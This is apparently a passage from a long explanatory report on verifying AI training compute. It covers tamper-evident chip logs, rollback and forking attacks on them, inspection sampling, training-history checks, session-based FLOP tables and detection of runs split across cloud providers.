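A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The chip hashes each reading separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single "root" hash remains. With four readings, the proof for minute 2 is the hash of minute 1 and the combined hash of minutes 3 and 4. The auditor hashes the reading for minute 2, hashes the result with each of those two hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root.

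Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of readings it can hold. Sixteen levels hold 65,536 readings and 17 hold 131,072, so a proof for one of the 129,600 entries needs at most 17 hashes:

17 × 32 bytes = 544 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach built a log of this kind in 2009 and described it in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. With 80 million entries, its proofs took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

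The auditor also has to check that today's log extends yesterday's. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees for this. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. The auditor already has the root for the first four and needs one more hash, which covers the three new entries. If combining the two gives the new root, nobody has altered, removed or reordered the first four.

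Such a "consistency proof" can be slightly longer than a proof for one entry. It needs at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes, for a log of 129,600 readings. The standard also marks readings and combined hashes differently before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

Each point in Crosby and Wallach's tree can also store a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest value. A compute meter could store their sum. The root would then fix the chip's 90-day total, about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and each proof would let the auditor check the additions between one reading and the root. That check would miss a mistake elsewhere in the tree, so the auditor should choose readings at random. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody audits it. An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can falsify the entries under it.

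### Deleting the newest entries

If the operator deletes the last ten readings, the remaining log is shorter but every hash and signature in it is still valid. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes a closing record when it finishes a log, then erases the last key. An attacker who deletes some entries can't create a closing record at the new end, because the key for that position no longer exists.

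A chip that works for years would have to report before its log closes. It could send the auditor its latest signed root and entry count once a day. It could also keep logging when idle, so that an hour without work produces 60 zeros instead of a gap. The operator could then delete only the readings made since the last report without contradicting it. In the example cluster, one day's computation is about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.1% of the run.

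The operator might stop sending reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that limit their own functions unless they receive confirmation that a report arrived. It also describes a check that works without this feature. If the auditor knows how many chips the operator has and the operator claims they ran almost continuously, the operator has to hand over every record to account for all that chip time.

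### Restoring an old copy

If an operator deletes readings from the disk, the chip's next root will still depend on them, and the operator won't be able to supply the missing data. A determined operator would therefore try to return the chip itself to an earlier state, which security researchers call a rollback attack.

The chip has to keep its current key and latest hash somewhere while the power is off. If it uses ordinary storage, the operator can copy the contents on day 60, let the chip work for another day, switch it off and restore the copy. The copy contains the key from day 60, which the chip had since erased, so the log continues from that day with valid signatures and the extra day's work is missing. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman explain in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that trusted execution environments don't solve this problem by themselves, because they protect a program only while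 it is running.

The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a hardware counter that can only go up. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes how systems such as Memoir and Nimble use one. They hash everything the program has stored, add the counter's current value, and sign the result. If the chip restarts with a record marked 60 and the counter reads 61, the record is out of date. In *CRISP*, a system by Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024), the program halts when it finds such a mismatch.

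Counters in commercial hardware are slow, and many wear out. The first three columns below come from figures that Hartono and colleagues collected, and the last shows how long each counter would work if a meter incremented it every minute.

| Counter | Maximum number of increases | Time for each | Life at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into Intel's SGX, a protected area of its processors | 1.05 million | 80–250 milliseconds | 2 years |
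| Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on many computers | 300,000–1.4 million | About 25 milliseconds | 7 months to 2.7 years |
| Protected block in eMMC flash storage | 4.3 billion | About 20 milliseconds | About 8,000 years |
| Four servers running ROTE | Unlimited | 1–3 milliseconds | Unlimited |

Even the weakest counter would last 34 years if it increased once an hour, but the operator could then roll back up to an hour of readings without creating a mismatch. Hartono and colleagues accept a similar gap when their system groups several updates under one increase, and they let programs wait for the counter to catch up.

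SGX's own counters can no longer be used. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) describes them as unavailable, and Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* confirms that the company's Linux development kit lacks the functions for using them.

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) avoids the wear by having several machines store one another's counts. It is designed so that an attacker would have to reset all of the machines to their initial state. A customer renting machines from several companies could reasonably rely on that. In a data centre with one owner, the operator can switch off every machine at once, so at least one machine would have to belong to the auditor.

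Detecting a rollback doesn't recover the lost readings. *Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes systems that only detect the attack from those that can also restore enough data to continue. If a system can only detect rollbacks, an attacker can use one to shut the program down. An operator might accept losing a meter to destroy an incriminating record, so the rules would need to penalize missing data, for example by assuming that the chip ran at peak speed throughout the gap.

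### Showing different logs to different auditors

An operator might also keep two versions of a log, each with valid signatures, and show one to a national regulator and the other to a foreign inspector. The operator could do this if it managed to run two copies of the logging program with the same key. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* finds that developers usually discuss rollback but largely dismiss this kind of copying, even though poorly placed counter checks can fail to prevent it.

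Merkle proofs don't expose the deception, because each version is consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can evade their standard's checks this way, so they treat each log as a trusted party. An auditor of AI chips couldn't trust the chips' operator in the same way.

The auditors could compare the roots they have received, or the operator could publish each root where everyone can see it. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing in a newspaper for a related timestamping service. Another Merkle tree could combine the latest roots from all the chips in the example cluster into one 32-byte hash, so the operator could make one announcement a day instead of 20,000. A further 15 hashes would link any chip's log to the published hash.

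Some public logs now use witnesses, which are outside parties that remember the last root they signed for each log. A witness signs a new root only after checking a proof that it extends the old one, so an honest witness won't sign two conflicting versions of the log. Auditors can require a minimum number of signatures. With 15 witnesses and a minimum of ten, two conflicting roots would need 20 signatures between them, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both.

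*Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, reports fifteen witness devices in use with custodians around the world. However, one team, TrustFabric, is behind the whole network, and the article calls for more independent organizations to join. Mih (2026) has drafted a format for logs that stay on the operator's own machines, with only signed checkpoints sent to witnesses. This is close to what a chip meter would need, but it is an individual's proposal, not an internet standard.

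Chips' logs could also serve as a partial check on one another. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that regularly exchange their latest hashes and record the ones they receive in their own logs. To rewrite one chip's history, an operator would also have to alter the log of every chip that had recorded the affected hashes.

### Cutting the power

If a chip saves its count once an hour, a power cut just before a save removes almost an hour of work from the count. Across the example cluster, that is up to 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP. One cut hardly matters, but an operator who repeated it every hour could keep nearly the whole run out of the count.

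O'Gara and colleagues discuss rounding the counter up when the chip restarts, as well as adding a capacitor to power one last save. If the chip added a full hour at peak speed after each unexplained stop, cutting the power would always increase the recorded total. A crash on an honest operator's chip would add only 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, about 0.1% of the chip's total for the 90 days.

A crash can also look like a rollback. A chip has to raise its counter and save its record, and the power may fail between the two steps. The counter is then ahead of the record when the chip restarts, as it would be after an attack. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) warns that the program might then wrongly report an attack by an honest server. Solutions exist, but they require either changes to the hardware or a more complicated procedure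 for saving data. That procedure works only if the program can repeat its last step and get exactly the same result.

An insider can exploit this ambiguity. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* considers an attacker who watches the log as it grows and then tries to rewind the machine to a past state. It finds that existing schemes fail against this attacker, even when they have a small amount of protected memory. It proposes a scheme that adds a pair of keys that change at different rates.

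The chips could instead stay on for the whole period between inspections and keep their records in memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests two ways to confirm that they did. The chip's software could securely log how long the chip has been running, or the auditor could give the chip a secret password at startup and ask for it back later, since a chip that had lost power would have lost the password. In a cluster of 20,000 chips, some will restart because of ordinary faults, so an auditor would have to allow for a normal failure rate and investigate chips that exceed it.

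### Usage recorders in recycled chips

Researchers have already built meters that nobody can turn back, to detect used chips sold as new. Dealers sometimes remove these chips from discarded equipment, and a worn chip can fail early in a military or financial system. The meters are small recorders that show how long a chip has been in use.

One type of recorder relies on the ageing of transistors. It uses ring oscillators, which are loops of simple circuits that switch on and off at a regular speed and slow down as their transistors wear. The recorder compares the speed of a loop that has been running with that of a reference loop that has mostly been off. A 2012 design could reliably identify a used chip after about a month of use, and a 2016 version could do so after three days. Small manufacturing differences between the loops obscure shorter periods of use.

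The other type is closer to a compute meter. It counts either clock cycles or how often part of the circuit switches, and saves the count in antifuses. An antifuse starts as a break in a circuit, and a pulse of current permanently turns it into a connection. Each antifuse can therefore change from 0 to 1 but never back, so restoring an old copy of the chip's files doesn't reset the count.

However, every new record permanently uses up memory. The University of California's *Innovative Sensors for Detection of Counterfeited ICs* notes that antifuse recorders take up a large area when users want more precise information. At one antifuse per interval, a five-year record would need 1,825 antifuses to log every day, 43,800 to log every hour and 2.6 million to log every minute. A practical meter could save a coarse count in antifuses and keep the detailed log in ordinary storage, protected by hashes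 and signatures.

A chip can therefore carry a permanent count of its own use, but these recorders measure time or circuit activity and would need a different input to count FLOP. They were also designed to guard against dealers in scrap electronics, who gain little from an expensive attack on one chip. The operator of a large cluster might gain a great deal from defeating a design that all its chips share.

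### When the reading itself is false

A perfect log preserves whatever reading it is given, even a false one. If something changes minute 2's count from 25 to 5 before the chip hashes it, the chip will sign the wrong number, and every later proof will confirm that nobody has altered it since. In the email that Travis H. reproduced, Kelsey warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Witnesses can't detect the false reading, because they check only that a log has grown consistently. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* treats checking whether the entries are reliable as a separate task that someone else must do.

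Current Nvidia chips leave their raw counts unsigned in memory the operator controls, so the operator could change them before they are signed. Researchers have broken protected execution environments with physical attacks, so an auditor can't assume that a valid signature came from an uncompromised chip.

A break-in can also be hard to date. Schneier and Kelsey expect a machine to log any attempt to tamper with it, and an attacker who takes control after that entry is written can't remove it unnoticed. But if the attack succeeds without triggering an entry, the attacker can continue the log normally and perhaps record a fake attack several hours later. The auditor would then trust the readings the attacker wrote during those hours.

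## How would an auditor store, collect and sample the records?

The example cluster would produce 20,000 logs. Someone has to store them, which is easier than the auditor's job of deciding which logs to read and which chips to visit.

### Three levels of detail

A 64-byte log entry can hold a 32-byte hash, a time stamp and three counts. The table compares one such entry a minute, a single running total, and Petrie and Aarne's full list of operations, which takes up 10 kilobytes per second for each chip.

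| Record | One chip, 90 days | Example cluster, 90 days | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 8 bytes | 160 kilobytes | Permanent memory inside the chip |
| One entry a minute | 8.3 megabytes | 166 gigabytes | The host computer's disk, with the latest hash in the chip |
| Full list of operations | 78 gigabytes | 1.6 petabytes | The operator's storage servers |

Even the full list is cheap to store. Cankaya and colleagues price a 28-terabyte hard drive at about €500, so 1.6 petabytes would take 56 drives and cost about €28,000. Collecting the list in one place is harder. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to it every second. A million chips would add ten gigabytes a second, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write. No single device could hold the whole list for long, so many devices would have to analyse it in parts.

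### When a chip fails or changes hands

Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours, based on figures from Meta's training of Llama 3. The example cluster runs for 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days, so its operator could expect about 860 failures in that time. Many of those chips would work again after a restart or repair. If a chip fails permanently, a total stored only inside it is lost, but the log on the host's disk survives. A signed report each day would limit the loss to one day's count.

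Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a directory of every AI chip and its owner. Owners would update it when they sell a chip or when one breaks. A resold chip's counter doesn't return to zero, so the buyer and seller would need a signed reading from the day of the sale. Without one, the auditor might attribute the seller's work to the buyer.

Scrapping a chip could destroy evidence of tampering. A sensible rule would require a final reading and make the operator keep the dead chip until an inspector has seen it. Shavit proposes that the authorities investigate if an operator loses many chips or destroys them beyond recognition.

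### Ways of handing records over

With constant reporting, each chip signs its records and sends them to a server that the auditor trusts. In one version of Shavit's design, the chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt. The operator then can't withhold a record, and the auditor might notice a large run before it passes a legal threshold. But a fault in the server could stop the whole cluster, and the method doesn't suit data centres kept offline for security. A live feed also shows when a company starts and stops its largest runs, which would be useful information for its competitors.

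Petrie and Aarne suggest releasing logs after a set delay, when the technical secrets in them are less valuable. But an auditor may then discover a violation only after the developer has finished the model and copied it. The chips would still have to send hashes immediately, or the operator could use the delay to rewrite the logs.

Inspectors on site can check that a chip exists, that the operator still has it, and that nobody has opened it, none of which a remote report can prove. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the data centres. An operator who didn't want them inside could send selected chips to a neutral site, after removing any storage that held secrets. The main cost is labour. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips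 a year, so checking every chip in the example cluster would take 20 inspectors one year.

The least intrusive option is a sealed record that stays with the operator until something goes wrong, like an aircraft's black box. It costs little and normally exposes nothing. However, a training run that exceeds a legal threshold causes no incident that would give anyone a reason to open the record. The operator would also have to keep the record for years in case an incident occurred later.

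An auditor can combine these methods by collecting hashes continuously and asking for the data behind only a few of them. Shavit's design does this and adds physical inspections.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

Shavit's meter records which model a chip was working on, and leaves the auditor to work out the amount of computation from the developer's own files. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of the current weights, known as a shard. The audit works as follows:

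1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its shard to the operator's storage. It saves a hash of the shard in memory that only the firmware can write to. If the operator could predict these moments, they could swap in fake weights just beforehand.
2. For every run, the operator keeps a training history. This contains the code and settings, the data in the order used, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of all the weights. The auditor receives only hashes of it.
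3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They match each serial number to the directory, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The operator must provide a training history that accounts for each hash. The auditor chooses parts of that history to test.
5. The operator loads the real data onto a neutral cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster checks the data against the hashes, starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the logged shard.
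6. The cluster reports only whether the history passed. It can then calculate the run's total FLOP, or check any other rule, without showing the auditor the data.

The comparison in step 5 allows for small differences, because chips don't reproduce a long calculation exactly. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs are very unlikely to produce matching shards by chance.

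Shavit would also require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. This would stop a developer from passing off the continuation of a long run as a new one, which cluster membership records alone can't do.

The operator has to keep the copied shards until an inspector asks for them. The example cluster would make about 180,000 copies in 90 days. If each filled the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, they would take up 14.4 petabytes, which would require about €260,000 of hard drives. The operator would also have to keep histories for small runs, because an inspector can't tell from a shard how large its run was.

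### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a run used 1% of an operator's chips, as the example cluster would if its owner had two million. A random inspection has a 99% chance of missing the run, and 300 inspections all miss it with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5%. They therefore have a 95% chance of finding it. In general,

inspections needed = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*),

where *p* is the desired chance of finding the run and *q* is the chance that one inspection finds it. With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.01, the answer is 299.

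Shavit's full equation gives *s*, the number of inspections in each monitoring period:

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − (*H* ÷ *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*f* × *m*)))] × (*m* ÷ *T*)

- *H* is the size of the run in FLOP.
- *a* is the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- *T* is the length of the run in days.
- *C* is the number of chips the operator owns.
- *f* is the number of snapshots each chip takes per day.
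- *m* is the length of the monitoring period in days.

*H* ÷ *aTC* is the share of the operator's chips that the run needs. The term with e is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot, which is 95% over a 30-day period at one snapshot every ten days. Including this term raises the number of visits in the 1% case from 299 to 314. If the run lasts 90 days, inspectors can spread these visits over three periods, at about 105 a month.

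Snapshots taken before a run passes the legal limit don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs of at least twice the threshold *H*. An auditor can correct for this by setting *H* at half the legal limit.

The next table shows Shavit's estimates of the inspections needed each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. They assume H100s working at full speed.

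| Size of run | Operator with 1,000 chips | With 100,000 chips | With 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips to finish in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

A run ten times larger needs about a tenth as many inspections, so sampling works best for the runs regulators care about most. Faster chips increase the number of inspections needed, because a run of a given size then uses fewer chips. Shavit estimated that catching a 10^25 FLOP run would take 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors if there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

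An operator can do little to avoid detection by changing the number of chips in a run. Using fewer chips for longer gives inspectors more opportunities to find each one. In Shavit's analysis, stretching a run to 100 times its original length lowered the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time spreads the same number of snapshots over more chips, which makes detection more likely.

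The sample has to be drawn at random from all the chips the operator owns. An inspector who checked 300 chips in one building to save on travel would learn nothing about a run in another.

The same formula works for log records, which are much easier to check than chips. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, however many records there are. The example cluster's minute-by-minute logs would contain 2.6 billion records.

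### Can a developer prove a training history?

Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor can test only parts of the history, and a developer might forge a history that passes. Shavit's test builds on proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found ways to produce false proofs with little computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) is one of the papers on these weaknesses. Shavit's test has to withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true history and may be willing to use more computation on a forgery than the original run took.

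*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added tests that need little enough computation to use on every part of a training run. A language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should show a jump in performance on the data declared for that stage. The paper also used a hash of the dataset to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of data would then change the whole order, which makes it hard to construct a false history that leads to the same model.

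In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, these tests detected histories spliced from two runs and histories with invented checkpoints. They used about 1.3% as much computation as the training did. For the example cluster, that would be 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or the output of 260 chips over the same 90 days.

The tests are weaker against training on extra, undeclared data, which is also a way to hide computation. An auditor can't test a model on undisclosed data and can only repeat parts of the run. Repeating parts of the run will probably catch additions spread throughout training, but could miss a modest amount added in a few places. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which generates much of its data during training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that the team tested attacks only one at a time, so a combination might succeed.

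*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step and repeats about 1% of them during the run. The system reliably caught developers who added, removed or swapped enough data to corrupt a model. By the same sampling formula as before, a developer who altered 300 steps would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer. At that rate, the example cluster's 90-day run would take 107 days.

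However, the recording software runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter the disguised program that signs the records. This may be reasonable for their main purpose, checking published research, but it is risky when a company or government has physical control of the chips.

*OVIG* (2026) and *SciCheck* (2026) also repeat selected stretches of training. *SciCheck* reduces storage as well. After each pass through the data, the developer publishes a hash covering all the checkpoints from that pass. An unpredictable random draw then selects the stretches to test, and the developer deletes the checkpoints for the rest. Combining this with Shavit's design would be difficult, because the developer would also need to keep the checkpoints around every snapshot that an inspector might later ask about.

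Repeating a calculation also has limits as evidence. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, points out that a record may be unaltered and exactly repeatable yet not come from the training procedure it describes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting code and data designed to fool partial repeats as an open problem.

### Chips missing from the directory

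Sampling can find only chips listed in the directory. If the example cluster's 20,000 chips are among an operator's two million listed ones, 300 inspections will probably expose the run, but no number of inspections will expose it if the chips are unlisted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so better inspections of known chips don't help if unknown ones are easy to obtain.

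At 40% utilization, only about 800 chips like those in the example cluster could pass the European threshold in a year, and about 8,000 could pass the American one. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. The system can reliably detect only runs that are too large for these chips to carry out.

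*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories able to make suitable chips in 2023. Monitors there could count the chips and record every transfer. The last recorded holder would be responsible for any that went missing. The House amendment's record would be only a partial directory because it would cover only exported chips.

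Shavit's design would also let operators exempt some of their listed chips from taking snapshots, because the firmware can't reliably recognize AI training. Until it can, the inspections would cover only the chips that operators agreed to include.

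## How do thousands of chip records add up to one training run?

Even if every chip's records are accurate, they add up to a total for the site, while legal thresholds apply to a single model. Counting unrelated jobs together makes a run look too large. For example, the example cluster's 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP could have trained eight separate models, each below the European threshold. An operator could also hide a large run by spending the whole total on one model but declaring seven jobs, each secretly continuing the last. Each job would use 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so an auditor who treated them separately would find none above the threshold.

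The total is still a ceiling on any one job. An auditor can lower it by subtracting work that the operator has accounted for, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a processor beside each chip could confirm when the chip was idle or offline. If the example cluster's operator accounts for 5.3 × 10^25 of the 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP as other work, the remaining 9 × 10^24 is too little for a run above the European threshold. But if the operator has overstated the other work by 2%, the true remainder reaches the threshold.

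### A count that travels with the data

Petrie and Aarne avoid both errors by following the data from chip to chip. In their design, everything a chip sends or receives passes through its guarantee processor, which also keeps a count of the chip's own FLOP. The count could come from the chip's counters, from the code it runs or from its power use. The method has four steps:

1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to erase its memory, then switches it on again.
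2. The guarantee processor creates a new session ID and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its whole table, which lists every session it knows of and the FLOP performed in each.
4. The receiving processor adds any sessions that its own table lacks. Where both tables list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

The sum of a chip's table is the amount of computation that could have influenced the data on that chip. A single running total would be simpler but would count some work twice, as Petrie and Aarne show with two chips:

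| Event | With a single running total | With a table of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A performs 2,000 FLOP | A has 2,000 | A's table: A 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more | B has 3,000 | B's table: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's table: A 2,000, B 1,000, or 3,000 in all |

The chips did 3,000 FLOP of work. In a training run, the overcount would grow quickly because chips exchange results constantly. If two chips kept adding each other's totals, the figure would double with every exchange, and ten exchanges would multiply it by about a thousand. Keeping the higher count for each session avoids this, because a session's count never falls and the highest value is therefore always the latest. Late or repeated messages don't change the total.

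Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so a table of a million sessions takes about 30 megabytes. That is small next to the gigabytes that chips in a large run already exchange. The example cluster's table would need about 0.6 megabytes.

A chip may start sending a result before it has finished calculating, so the attached table would miss the last operations. The processor therefore adds an allowance for them in advance and halts the transmission if the chip exceeds it. The resulting error stays small because receivers never add the allowances together.

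Two jobs that exchange no data end up with separate tables, even if their chips are in the same building. The count can still be too high. If a chip spends a week serving customers and then joins a training run, that week's operations are added to the run's count unless the operator restarts the chip first. The count leaves out work that never leads to a message, but this omits little, because a chip's next message also reports any earlier failed attempts.

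This is still a rough design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that writing software for basic checks of this kind would take four person-years, once researchers have built the guarantee processor and a reliable way to log each chip's operations.

### Earlier work disguised as outside data

Text from the internet arrives without a table, so a developer could pass off the results of earlier computation as ordinary data. The new run would then appear not to build on any earlier computation. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". As a first defence, the guarantee processor would hash all data that comes from outside and record the hash and the amount of data in its table. They propose two ways to deal with those entries.

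One is an audit, in which an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by tracing the sources of random samples, and certifies that people produced it. The weights of Reflection AI's Beam model, for example, would fill about one terabyte, and its 23.8 trillion training tokens would fill about 95 terabytes, at roughly four bytes each. Weights hidden in a dataset of that size would make up about 1% of it. By the same formula as for chip inspections, 299 random samples would have a 95% chance of including some of the weights, though the auditor would still have to recognize them.

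The other remedy is an enforced delay. The chips would accept outside data only if an auditor, or a public blockchain, had recorded its hash long enough ago. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if the hardware stopped every run at 10^26 FLOP and the delay were three months, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the delays would total 27 months, plus the time the runs themselves take.

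By then the effort might be pointless. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after 30 months a developer could match the 10^27 FLOP model with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the limit.

Chips that handle customer requests can't wait for either remedy, so Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of unexplained data through, as long as the processor keeps a tally to ensure the total stays small.

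### Failed chips, generated data and merged models

Chip failures cause few problems for the count. When a chip breaks down, its last reported figure stays in the other chips' tables. Any work it did after that report is missing from the count, but that work never reached the model either. The replacement chip starts a new session and receives the run's history along with the weights.

Restarting the whole run is harder, because the saved weights on disk would look like outside data. Petrie and Aarne's design handles this by attaching a signed certificate with the full table to data that leaves the chips. But every restart creates new sessions, which add entries to the table. If the example cluster's operator switched all 20,000 chips off and on after each of the roughly 860 failures expected in 90 days, the table would grow to 17 million entries and almost 500 megabytes. Some devices could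 summarize groups of sessions to save space, but a summary without the session IDs could bring back double counting.

Training data generated by another model is a harder case. Suppose the example cluster's finished model (the "teacher") writes the training text for a small "student" model, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The text's certificate lists every session that contributed to it, including the teacher's entire training run. The student's table then adds up to 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 20 times the FLOP used to train the student itself. If a company used each model to write or filter data for the next, every new model's total would include the counts of all its predecessors. Because the table lists sessions separately, an auditor could subtract the teacher's share if the law didn't count it.

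Leaving the teacher out also has a drawback, since the total then understates the computation behind the student. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 partly learned. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing an existing model can cut training computation by up to about a factor of ten. A student just below the European threshold might therefore be as capable as a model trained from scratch with nearly 10^26 FLOP.

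The table can include the teacher model only if it ran on metered chips. If a developer buys text from another company's unmetered model, the auditor has a hash of the text but no record of how it was produced. Casper and colleagues would allow a reasonable estimate in such cases, which the developer would have to justify in an itemized report.

Listing each session separately prevents double counting when models are merged. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, makes two specialized versions with another 10^25 each, and averages their weights. Adding the two versions' totals counts the base model twice and gives 10^26, the American threshold. The combined table lists the base model's sessions only once, so it gives the correct total of 6 × 10^25.

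This works only if the files are merged on metered hardware. Each certificate applies to one file, so averaging two files on an ordinary processor produces a third file that neither certificate covers. DiLoCo's synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, so it would need its own guarantee processor.

### One run at several cloud companies

Without such hardware, an auditor of rented chips has to rely on cloud companies' records. The next table shows two ways to split the example cluster's run equally among seven of these companies.

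| What each company sees | Parts run one after another | Parts run at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | About 2,860 |
| Duration | 13 days | 90 days |
| Total | 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Speed | 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second | 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second |

Each cloud company sees a total amount of computation below the European threshold. The speed of computation is more revealing, because a customer using 20,000 chips could pass that threshold in about two weeks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, therefore recommends recording both the total and the speed.

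Seferis and Fist turn this into a detection method. For each job, a cloud company checks three measurements against set limits: total computation, speed, and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. Where the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job, so that the pieces of a divided run are still flagged. Software then adds up each customer's suspect jobs if they follow one another, or if they run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. If the combined computation or speed is too high, an inspector investigates.

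Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a frontier model trained below it would take at least three to four years. They reason that developers want to finish within about 18 months, and that a model that takes twice as long will be out of date. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a period of three years, the limit is about 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 2,600 of the example cluster's chips. For the European threshold, it would be only about 260 chips. Many companies that train nothing rent that many, so inspectors could face many false alarms. They accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer runs, and assume that few customers are large enough to need inspecting.

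Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they reason from assumptions and did not test the method on real job records. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies already collect the necessary measurements, know who their customers are, and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. They acknowledge that such reporting only partly exists.

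They identify one case in which the method fails. If the parts of a run train almost independently and combine only at the end, too little data passes between them to link them. They doubted that this approach would work at frontier scale, because the low-communication experiments they cited had reached only about a billion weights. Google has since trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, which weakens that argument, although the parts of that run did exchange data regularly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also questions whether regulators can still assume that frontier training needs large, detectable clusters.

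A training run spread over several sites is not in itself a sign of evasion. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) presents distributed training as a way for Europe to build frontier models with its existing capacity.

### Matching records between companies

To reassemble a divided run, cloud companies would first need to recognize the same customer under different names. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would make each company responsible for detecting when one entity controls several of its accounts. To match customers across companies, they would need a shared identifier tied to the customer's real owner, which could be a code instead of a name. Even then, two partner firms could each train half of a model under their own names. Casper and colleagues would cover this case by defining a developer to include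 all the legal entities that formally collaborate on a model.

The records also have to show that the jobs belong together. For parts that run in parallel, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which network addresses. Each company sees only its own end of a connection, so the companies would have to compare logs with synchronized timestamps. Parts that run in sequence may have no direct connection, because the customer can store the weights elsewhere in between. A signed certificate that travelled with the weights would link these parts, but that again requires the metered hardware.

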